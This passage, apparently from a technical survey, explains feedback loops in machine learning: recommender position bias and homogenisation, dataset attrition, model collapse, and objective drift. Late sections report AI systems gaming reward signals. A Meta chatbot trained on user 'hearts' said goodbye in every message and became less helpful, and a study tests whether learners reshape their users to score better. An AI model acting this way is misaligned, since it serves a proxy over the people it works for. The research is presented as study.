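| 20% | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 10 | 50 | 0.16 |

In the last row, one extra click raises the estimate by 0.05. The shop would need about 42,000 page views to make this estimate as precise as the one in the first row. If it has 100 equally good products at such low positions, the one that gets the most clicks by chance will appear to have an appeal of about 0.9. A shop that promotes the product with the highest estimate will then be choosing by chance. This error at least corrects itself, because the promoted product collects plenty of clicks once it reaches the top.

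A common compromise is to cap the weights. With a cap of 10, the standard error in the last row falls to 0.03, but the average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so most of the position bias returns.

### Simulated recommenders

With repeated retraining, such skews can build up across a catalogue. Chaney and her co-authors simulated 100 users on a platform that added ten new items per round. Users had fixed tastes and chose one item each round, based on its rank and what they knew of their own preferences. The researchers compared four common recommender types with two benchmarks, one that ranked items at random and one that ranked them by each user's true preferences. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen.

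When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity seen under ideal recommendations. When they retrained every round, all four pushed similarity above that level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who got less out of the platform were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. Matrix factorisation infers tastes from patterns in past choices, while content filtering matches items to users by their attributes. Both made users' choices alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

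Past clicks also distort the tests engineers use to compare recommenders. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing on held-out records favours algorithms similar to the one that produced them, so a better but different system may look worse. In a preliminary trial, they found that weighting could both make users less alike and increase their enjoyment.

The recommender in that simulation changed people's choices but not their tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change too. Their simulated user has an interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For some items, a click raises μ by a small step and not clicking lowers it by the same amount. For others, the effect is reversed. For an item of the first kind, if the step is 0.01 and μ starts at 1, the user clicks 73% of the time at first, and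 the average drift raises this to 95% after about 280 showings.

The system picked five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Every recommender except a random one soon narrowed both its selection and the user's strongest interests to about five items. The narrowing was worse when the system knew the user's current interests perfectly, because it then kept showing the items most likely to get a click, and each click strengthened the user's interest in that item. Two bandit algorithms slowed the drift but didn't stop it while the catalogue stayed the same size. Adding new items fast enough stopped the drift for these two algorithms and for the random recommender.

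The results depend heavily on the simulation's rule for how tastes change. Under that rule, even random recommendations eventually push interests to extremes, though much more slowly. The simulation can therefore be used to compare recommenders, but not to show that real tastes move to extremes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly, which makes the rule hard to check.

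Newer simulations start from real purchase or listening records, but their results can seem to conflict. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the feedback loop broadened what individuals bought while concentrating total demand on fewer items. Both can happen at once if, for example, 100 people who each bought only their own favourite product follow recommendations to spend half their money on the same two bestsellers. Each person then buys three products instead of one, but two products take half of all sales. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which uses data from online retail and music streaming, separates the effect of following more recommendations from the effect of time. When the share of recommended choices was held fixed, individual variety fell over time for every recommender and dataset tested. A platform could therefore broaden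 people's choices at first and narrow them later.

### Experiments on real platforms

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements to Netflix's recommendation system made viewing less concentrated on a few titles. The field experiment covered 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the existing system, and the other received every improvement that Netflix released during the test. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squared shares of all titles, which gives 1 if everyone watches the same title and 0.01 if 100 titles have equal shares. The improvements reduced this index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so people weren't simply getting more varied suggestions that they didn't want.

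Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests popular titles when it has too little data to tell whether a viewer would like other ones. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it does this less often. The gains went mainly to moderately popular titles. The less popular half of the catalogue gained very little, probably because those titles still get too few plays to learn from. All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project. More importantly for feedback, the experiment compares an older algorithm with newer ones, so it can't show what happens when the same algorithm retrains on its own data for years.

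*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a similar result for news. Compared with a control group, readers with personalised recommendations showed over 49% less popularity bias on one daily measure but only about 4% less on another. The bias was strongest among the least active readers, for whom a recommender has the least data.

An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform comes closer to testing the feedback loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a week in 2022 when the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. For randomly chosen users, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

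Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Because these users rarely saw it, they produced too few reactions to change the recommender's estimate. The promotion supplied the missing reactions, and the system then recommended more related videos by itself. If this is right, the platform had been stuck at a local optimum, and a short burst of exploration moved it to a point with more engagement, although this did little for people who needed sleep. The effects are surprisingly large, since each person received at most one promoted video and only 18.5% of the treatment group got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The randomised comparison shows that the promotion caused the increase, but the researchers infer from later feeds and behaviour that retraining made it last.

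None of these experiments compares a recommender over many rounds of retraining with one that doesn't learn from data it has influenced. The studies described here therefore show the excess similarity between users, the runaway interests and the steady loss of individual variety under retraining only in simulations. Jiang and his co-authors do cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens, a film-rating site, in which the range of films that users were recommended and rated narrowed over time. But the analysis did not establish whether tastes would have narrowed anyway.

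### A speech recogniser that loses its non-native speakers

A model's errors can also change who remains in the data. Speech recognisers make more errors on minority accents, and people whose words keep coming out wrong may stop using the product. The next model then trains on fewer of their recordings and may serve the remaining ones even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of group k by

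(users next round) = (users now) × ν(R_k) + b_k

R_k is the group's average loss, ν is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b_k is the number of newcomers.

One of their examples, adapted here to speech recognition, shows how a small imbalance grows. The recogniser has a single setting θ, and the ideal value is −1 for native speakers and +1 for non-native speakers. A user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their ideal value. Each month, a fraction e^(−loss) of users stays, and a thousand new people join from each group. Retraining minimises the average loss, which sets θ to the average of the current users' ideal values.

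If the groups are exactly equal, θ is 0 and they stay equal, but any small difference grows by about 10% a month. The table starts with 45% non-native speakers.

| Month | Native users | Non-native users | Loss, non-native | Non-native users who stay | Average loss, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,740 | 1,424 | 1.21 | 30% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2,157 | 1,287 | 1.57 | 21% | 0.94 |
| 20 | 3,675 | 1,118 | 2.35 | 10% | 0.72 |

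By month 20, non-native speakers make up only 23% of users, and 1,000 of the remaining 1,118 have just joined. The average loss has fallen by more than a quarter, so a company that watches only this number would think the product was improving. The balance is even more fragile with absolute instead of squared error, because the best setting is then the median, and a majority of one user moves it all the way to −1. If newcomers also stop arriving, non-native speakers can disappear from the training data completely. Fybish and Susnjak include this extreme case in their description of the sampling loop.

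The proposed remedy is to minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average. If 90% of users are native speakers, minimising the average puts θ at −0.8, with a loss of 0.04 for native speakers and 3.24 for non-native speakers. Minimising the worst group's loss returns θ to 0, where each group has a loss of 1. The average loss nearly triples, from 0.36 to 1, and the share of native speakers who stay falls from 96% to 37%. The harm is this large because one setting can't suit both accents. A recogniser with enough capacity to learn both could help one group with much less harm to the other.

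Most companies don't know which users belong to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the data could produce. The training algorithm sets a threshold η, ignores every example with a loss below it, and minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the rest. The company only has to decide how small a group it wants to protect, and the method limits the loss of every group of at least that size.

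In a simulated classification task with two initially equal groups, ordinary training served one group badly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while robust training kept accuracy near 80%. The researchers also tested autocomplete models by asking online workers to retype tweets in African-American English or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The survey measured reactions only once, and the researchers used the answers to simulate how users would leave over time. They have no data on speakers who actually stopped using a speech recogniser.

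Robust training has other drawbacks besides worse service for the majority. Mislabelled recordings also have high losses, so the method may concentrate on noise, and an attacker could exploit this by submitting bad examples. The high-loss examples may also come from several groups and not match any disadvantaged population. Hashimoto and his co-authors consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions for this reason.

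### Labels that come from the model

A model can skew later training data even if nobody leaves and every item is equally visible. Suppose people label their photos with an image tagger and post them online, and its developer later trains the next version on those photos. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider photos of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. If 67% of these photos in the training data are labeled "nurse", the most accurate tagger labels every such photo "nurse". When the tagger supplies 80% of new labels and people supply the rest correctly, the share of "nurse" labels among new photos rises from 67% to 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 67% = 93%.

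A tagger that samples its labels avoids this by choosing "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, so the mixture in the data stays the same. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the bias of their training data to within some error δ. They prove that if each round adds m human labels and k model labels, the bias of the model's output never moves more than

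δ(m + k)/m

from that of the human labels, however many rounds follow. The limit is easy to derive. Suppose the bias in the training data settles at B above the human level. The model adds at most δ, so its labels are at B + δ, and human labels are at 0. The mixture must again average B, which gives B = (B + δ)k/(m + k), or B = δk/m. Adding δ for the model's own error gives the bound. With 80% model labels it is 5δ, and with 50% it is 2δ. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset and that the tagger doesn't change which photos people take.

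Sampling makes labels less accurate for the individual user. In the nurse example, always choosing "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while drawing labels at random in the same proportions is right (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time. Sampling also preserves any bias in the human labels.

Some models that always choose their top label still behave like samplers. For example, a classifier might copy the label of the most similar training photo. If the photos give no clue to the profession, about two thirds of these nearest matches will be nurses. An earlier conjecture is that neural networks that fit their training data perfectly often behave similarly. This may explain the mild result in the first experiment, in which half of all images showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only about 0.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy had improved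 because the dataset was ten times as large.

The effect was much stronger in a task that asked a model to describe the people in a picture. In activities where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the bound allows any outcome. After 16 rounds, the share of "female" predictions reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied 50%. In activities with mostly male labels the share fell, so both stereotypes grew stronger.

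For text, the researchers compared a small language model that sampled its words with one that searched for the most probable continuation. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with search, which exceeded the estimated bound. Training the search-based model until it had almost memorised its data made it much more stable, but its perplexity on new text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 32 to 599. If developers can recognise the model's output, it's usually better to keep it out of the training data. Google researchers began watermarking the company's machine translations because they worried that their translation model would train on its own output.

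## Training generative models on their own output

The image tagger in the last section supplied only the labels for photos that people took, but a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, can produce the whole training example. Once its output is on the web, developers may collect it along with human work and train the next model on both.

Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the damage that training a generative model on its own output can cause, but they don't agree on what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) compares 28 prominent papers and finds at least eight definitions, some of which conflict. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little in common with the original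 data and often much less variety.

### How rare words disappear

Suppose a language model is only a table of word probabilities, and training sets each probability to the word's share of the training text. When the model is trained on its own output, each new probability is the word's share of that output.

1. Draw M words at random from the current table.
2. Set each word's new probability to its share of those M words.
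3. Draw the next M words from the new table, and so on.

A word that should appear once, on average, in a text of this length has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first sample. If it doesn't appear, its new estimated probability is zero, so no later sample can contain it. If it appears three times instead, its probability triples for the next round. Although these gains and losses cancel on average, a word can recover from a low count but not from zero. The table shows the chance that a word has disappeared.

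| Expected appearances in the first sample | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 14% |

If the original text has 1,000 different words of the rarest kind, about 840 of them disappear within ten rounds, and the other 160 appear about six times each. Shumailov and his co-authors point out that the process can only end when a single word remains. Each word's chance of being the survivor equals its original share of the text.

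That end usually takes a great many rounds to reach. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a word with λ appearances in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A word with 1,000 appearances is therefore almost certain to last 100 rounds. This suggests that models would lose rare names and unusual phrases long before ordinary vocabulary.

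### How variance shrinks

Numerical data lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose we fit a normal distribution to n numbers, draw n new numbers from it, and fit again. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero with probability 1, even if every estimate of the variance is unbiased. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. In a typical run, the variance halves about every 69 rounds with n = 100 and about every 6,900 rounds with n = 10,000.

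A few runs with a very large variance keep the average over many runs constant, so the average doesn't show this decline. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run. A developer trains one sequence of language models and lacks the resources to average over many.

All of these losses come from finite samples. If each sample were infinite and the model could represent the data exactly, refitting would return the same distribution, so every distribution would be a stable point. Shumailov and his co-authors regard sampling error as the main cause of collapse but list two others. A model may be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may introduce errors.

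### An experiment with Wikipedia text

To test this on a real language model, the same researchers used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which improved its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block in the training set, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and used it to generate a new one.

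Without any of the original text, the later models performed worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. In one example, the researchers gave the models a passage about who built medieval church towers, and the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced, so new errors replaced the rare cases in the original data.

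The design was severe because each generation's text replaced the previous dataset and because the models generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out unlikely words even if the model has learned them. Taori and Hashimoto had already found that it made a feedback loop much less stable than sampling did. Repeated phrases did not fully explain the collapse, since penalising repetition made the results worse and doubled the perplexity.

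### Replacing data or accumulating it

Developers normally keep at least some human writing in the data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote as many new stories as the original collection contained. The new stories replaced the existing training data in one version of the experiment and were added to it in the other.

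The error on test stories rose each round for every model under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. A larger training set explains only part of the difference, because models still deteriorated, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. These models sampled their words, so collapse under replacement doesn't require beam search. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so machine-written text can evidently be good training data for a smaller model.

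Linear regression shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose each model labels a new batch of data and adds fresh random noise. With replacement, the next model is trained only on the latest batch and absorbs all of its noise, so the squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's. With accumulation, the next model is trained on every batch so far, and batch i is only 1/i of the training set when it is added. Its noise therefore shifts the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

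| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A drawback of accumulation is that the hundredth model has to train on 100 times as much data as the first. Accumulation also works less well for some types of model. When Gerstgrasser and his co-authors trained variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on photos of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer had glasses or accessories.

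*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The paper also constructs cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse is arbitrarily fast even though the same fitting method would recover the true distribution if all the data were real. These cases are artificial, but they show that accumulation does not always prevent collapse.

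### A constant supply of real text

The original data can only preserve what people had already written. Developers also collect new human text, and Hardt applies his theory of stable signals to this case. Let P* be the true probabilities of the next word in a given context and P_t the model's. If a share λ of each round's data is the model's own output and the rest is fresh real text, an ideal refit gives

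P_{t+1} = (1 − λ) P* + λ P_t

The error P_t − P* is therefore multiplied by λ in every round. Suppose a word should have a probability of 2% but the first model gives it zero. With λ = 0.9, its probability is 1.3% after ten rounds and almost 1.8% after twenty. The error still vanishes even if the share of fresh text falls in proportion to 1/t, but part of it remains forever if the share falls in proportion to 1/t².

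Correction is much slower if developers keep all past data, because the early models' mistakes stay in the pool and each new batch is a smaller part of it. If the developers add the same amounts of real and generated text in each round, the error shrinks roughly as

t^(−s)

where s is the share of real text in each addition. With s = 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. With s = 0.5, it takes three times as many.

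This result is compatible with the case for accumulation because the two concern different errors. Accumulation limits the noise that each new batch adds. Hardt's formulas describe how quickly real data remove a mistake that the model already has, and without new real data the mistake remains. A developer who could recognise machine-written text would therefore do best to keep the human text and discard old generated text.

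Hardt's result assumes unlimited data in every round, perfect fitting, and contexts that never drop out of the training set. In practice, each round of training adds new error. If a round adds at most ν and passes on a share λ of the existing error, the total error can reach ν/(1 − λ), which is ten times ν when λ = 0.9. Taori and Hashimoto's upper bound on bias amplification contains the same factor, 1/(1 − λ).

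*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows this kind of build-up in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images and turn random noise into samples step by step. With 10% fresh data, the generated samples spread further and further from the true distribution. Their variance grew instead of shrinking, so a monitor that checks only for lost variety could miss the problem.

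Finite samples affect rare words most. In the example of the table of word probabilities, if 10% of each sample comes from the original distribution, a word that should appear ten times per sample is missing from about 2% of samples in the long run. A word that should appear once is missing from 67%, compared with 37% if all the data were real. Lost words can return through fresh text, but when there is only a little of it, the rarest words are absent most of the time.

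*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for normal distributions. Estimates can still approach the true values with any fixed share of real data, but the estimate of the mean does so more slowly as that share nears zero.

### When people choose which outputs to keep

In the cases so far, the training data were random samples of the model's output. But people tend to publish the best of several attempts, and developers often select training examples using ratings or a reward model that predicts those ratings. This selection changes the result even with unlimited data.

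Suppose a model writes in two styles, A and B. Users see two outputs at a time and choose one for the next training set. If the outputs differ in style, they choose A 60% of the time. When p is the share of A, the next share is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

Style A starts at 50% of the output and rises to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and almost 99% after twenty. B nearly disappears even though four in ten choices between the styles favoured it. If 10% of each round's training data come from a reference set with equal amounts of both styles, A levels off at 79%. If half the data come from that set, A levels off at 55%.

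In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) analyse this process for raters who disagree and sometimes choose inconsistently. Without reference data, training concentrates on the outputs with the highest average appeal, and the outcome is unstable. In the example, A eventually takes over if users choose it 51% of the time and disappears if they choose it 49% of the time. With K candidates per choice, Zhao et al. prove convergence to a single stable mixture if the share of reference data is above 1 − 1/K. For two candidates that means more than half, which few developers would accept. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the example has a single equilibrium with only 10% reference data.

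Users' tastes may also adapt to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences that move towards the average output of the latest model. Without reference data, any output that differs from the others in features users notice can then become the only one left, if it starts with a large enough advantage. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same equilibrium.

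We can see both results by changing one number in the two-style example. Suppose users choose A with probability 0.4 + 0.2p, so they slightly favour whichever style is more common.

| Reference data, half A and half B | Start with 55% A | Start with 45% A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% A | 0% A |
| 5% | 84% A | 16% A |
| 10% | 50% A | 50% A |

The starting point no longer affects the outcome once reference data make up more than about 9% of the total. The general proof requires a much larger share of reference data. Its bound on how much one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models is at least 6, so it can guarantee a single equilibrium only if less than a sixth of the data are synthetic. Wei and his co-authors' experiments with image generators and with GPT-2 on news text agreed with the theory. However, the preferences in the theory follow a formula, and how quickly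 real users' tastes adapt is an open question.

Filtering synthetic data for quality can do harm if the filter's standard is incomplete. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study organisations that can't pool their data, such as hospitals and banks. If a hospital keeps only synthetic records that resemble its own patients, it discards realistic records of conditions it rarely sees. The researchers prove that such filtering accelerates collapse. They reduced the loss of variety by building a shared reference from several organisations without exchanging the raw records. The next section covers whether the preferences used to select data measure what developers want.

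### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The estimate corrects for the known error rates of the programs used to detect AI text.

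*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole websites instead. It classifies a site as machine-written if a language model produced most of its prose with little human input. Among English-language sites with enough text to judge, the share rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The paper considers this a lower bound because its detector misses text from the newest models.

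Neither figure is the λ in Hardt's formula, because a page counts towards the 24% even if a person wrote it and used AI only for editing, and developers filter what they collect. Generated text is also less common on the best-connected sites (11.6% of pages) than on the least connected (27.5%). Even if 24% of a training set were raw model output, the factor 1/(1 − λ) would be only about 1.3. At 50% it would be 2, so the danger would grow slowly at first.

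Buying new data from people doesn't guarantee that people produced it. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 33 to 46% of crowd workers pasted in a language model's output instead of writing their own summaries. The paper also proves that a learner that can't distinguish true labels from replays of its own earlier predictions may, in the worst case, keep making mistakes forever.

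The web also contains the output of many models, which train on each other's text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents these models as a network and finds that a model collapses if a path leads to it from a model without a stable source of data. A model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if that text comes from a model that has such a source. The origin of synthetic text may therefore matter more to a developer than its quantity.

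Direct evidence of harm to commercial models is lacking. The language models that Shumailov's and Gerstgrasser's teams tested had at most 125 million parameters, and Shumailov's team decided against training a larger model from scratch because of the carbon emissions. Companies could also overlook early collapse, since a benchmark of common questions barely tests rare facts and phrases.

Training on human preferences, like model collapse, can make a model's output more uniform, even if none of its training text is synthetic. It is therefore doubtful that model collapse was the reason ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often in the spring of 2026, as some commentators claimed.

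## Objective drift: when the feedback signal stops measuring the goal

Developers can use ratings and clicks to choose training data only as long as a better score means a better output. Objective drift is the weakening of that link, which can happen even if nobody changes the loss formula. The lender in the first section caused it by moving struggling borrowers into new loans. In recommenders and language models, it has three common causes. Training can optimize a signal so heavily that it no longer tracks the goal. Developers can keep using a learned reward that they fitted to the outputs of older models. And users can adapt to the system or change because of it.

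### Goal plus error

We can write the signal for an output as the goal plus an error:

S = G + E

G is what the developer wants, such as a correct and useful answer. E is everything else that affects the signal, such as a rater's taste for flattery or an item's position on the page. Suppose G and E are independent and normally distributed, with variances σG² and σE². If an output's signal is s above average, its goal value is above average by an expected

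s × σG²/(σG² + σE²)

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula and interpret it to mean that optimisation effort goes partly to the goal and partly to noise, in proportion to their variances.

Suppose an assistant writes ten answers to every question, and its developer trains it on the one with the highest feedback signal. At first only some answers contain blunders, so their quality, which is the goal, varies a lot. After several rounds the blunders are gone, and the variance in quality among the ten answers has fallen to a third of its initial value.

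| | Variance of goal | Variance of error | Gain in signal | Gain in goal | Goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | 1 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1/2 |
| Easy improvements used up | 1/3 | 1 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 1/4 |

The gain in the signal falls by only 18%, but the gain in the goal falls by 59%. Three quarters of each improvement in the score is now error, even though the raters and the formula have not changed. The share that reflects progress toward the goal would also fall to 1/4 if the answers varied as much as before and the variance of the error tripled.

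A developer who knows the variances of the goal and the error can discount the signal accordingly. The discount matters most when some signals are noisier than others. If the goal variance is 1, a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected goal value of 1, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 3 implies only about 0.6. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of it as the easiest to deal with, but adds that the full calculation is often infeasible.

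### When more optimisation makes the goal worse

In this formula the goal always rises with the signal, if only slowly. Gao and colleagues found that the goal can also fall as the signal rises. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to get high scores from it. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its judgements, then optimised a language model to get high scores from the smaller models.

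The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. When Gao and colleagues drew n answers and kept the one with the best score, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at half the distance at which the gain disappears. For example, if the answer the reward model ranked best out of 60,000 were no better than a random one, the ideal number to draw would be about 32. The researchers chose the formula using data from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

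One possible reason for such a fall is that the errors have a heavy tail, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the goal and the error both have a variance of 1, but one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that adds 10 to its signal and nothing to its quality. Picking the answer with the highest signal raises the goal by 1.1 on average when there are 10 answers, and by 1.6 when there are 100. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the quirk. Such an answer almost always has the highest signal, so the average gain drops to about 1.0.

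El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it depends on the tail of the error. Their result assumes that goal and error are independent, which is rarely true in practice, since a flattering answer may also be a worse one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if goal and error both have light tails, but they construct a case with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation occurs.

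### Hearts and goodbyes

A test at Meta shows a signal failing with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would respond to a message with a heart, which users do for about 0.1% of messages. The signal looked promising because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The reward model's scores for ten earlier chatbot versions also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users.

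The researchers then trained three chatbots with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, changing only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

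In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The most heavily optimised chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user wanted to continue. At double the usual rate, though, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues think a more cheerful tone was the main change.

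The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the connection between hearts and helpfulness weakened. The earlier correlation of 0.95 couldn't have revealed this because it concerned only hearts, and because nobody had trained those ten versions to collect them.

### Reward models fitted to older answers

A reward model can also score answers inaccurately because its training data are out of date. It learns from raters' comparisons of answers by an earlier language model, but is then used to score answers that no rater has compared. Training the language model changes its answers, which causes a covariate shift in the reward model's inputs.

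Suppose the true value of an answer is 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, so the ideal length is 200 words. The old model wrote between 50 and 150 words, and in that range longer answers are better. A reward model that fits a straight line to those data gives a 400-word answer a value of about 9, but the true value is 0. A language model trained on this reward will write far too much. A reward model trained only on new comparisons among answers of about 400 words will favour shorter answers and may push the next language model well below 200 words. A flexible reward model trained on both sets of comparisons can learn that the best length lies in between.

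Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several ways to refresh a reward model. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model again. A larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of human raters, as in the study by Gao and colleagues. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and all of them still showed a little over-optimisation after four.

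Results also depended on which model each round started from. Restarting from the original language model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Runs that continued from the latest model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so a new reward model doesn't necessarily correct behaviour learned from the old one.

The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the language model and at most 160 million in each reward model. Pooling also benefited from a simulated rater whose preferences never changed, so a comparison from the first round was still correct in the fourth. If real users' preferences change, old comparisons can make a reward model less accurate, as a long training window did for the lender's model.

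### Users who change

The feedback signal can drift even if the developer keeps everything up to date, because the people who provide the feedback change. A system may also be able to improve its score by changing those people. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like or by making their tastes more predictable.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which training methods exploit the second option. In its simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error in the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number loses all its variance in the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the variance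 later, so it lowers the total error when the variance is larger than about 0.25.

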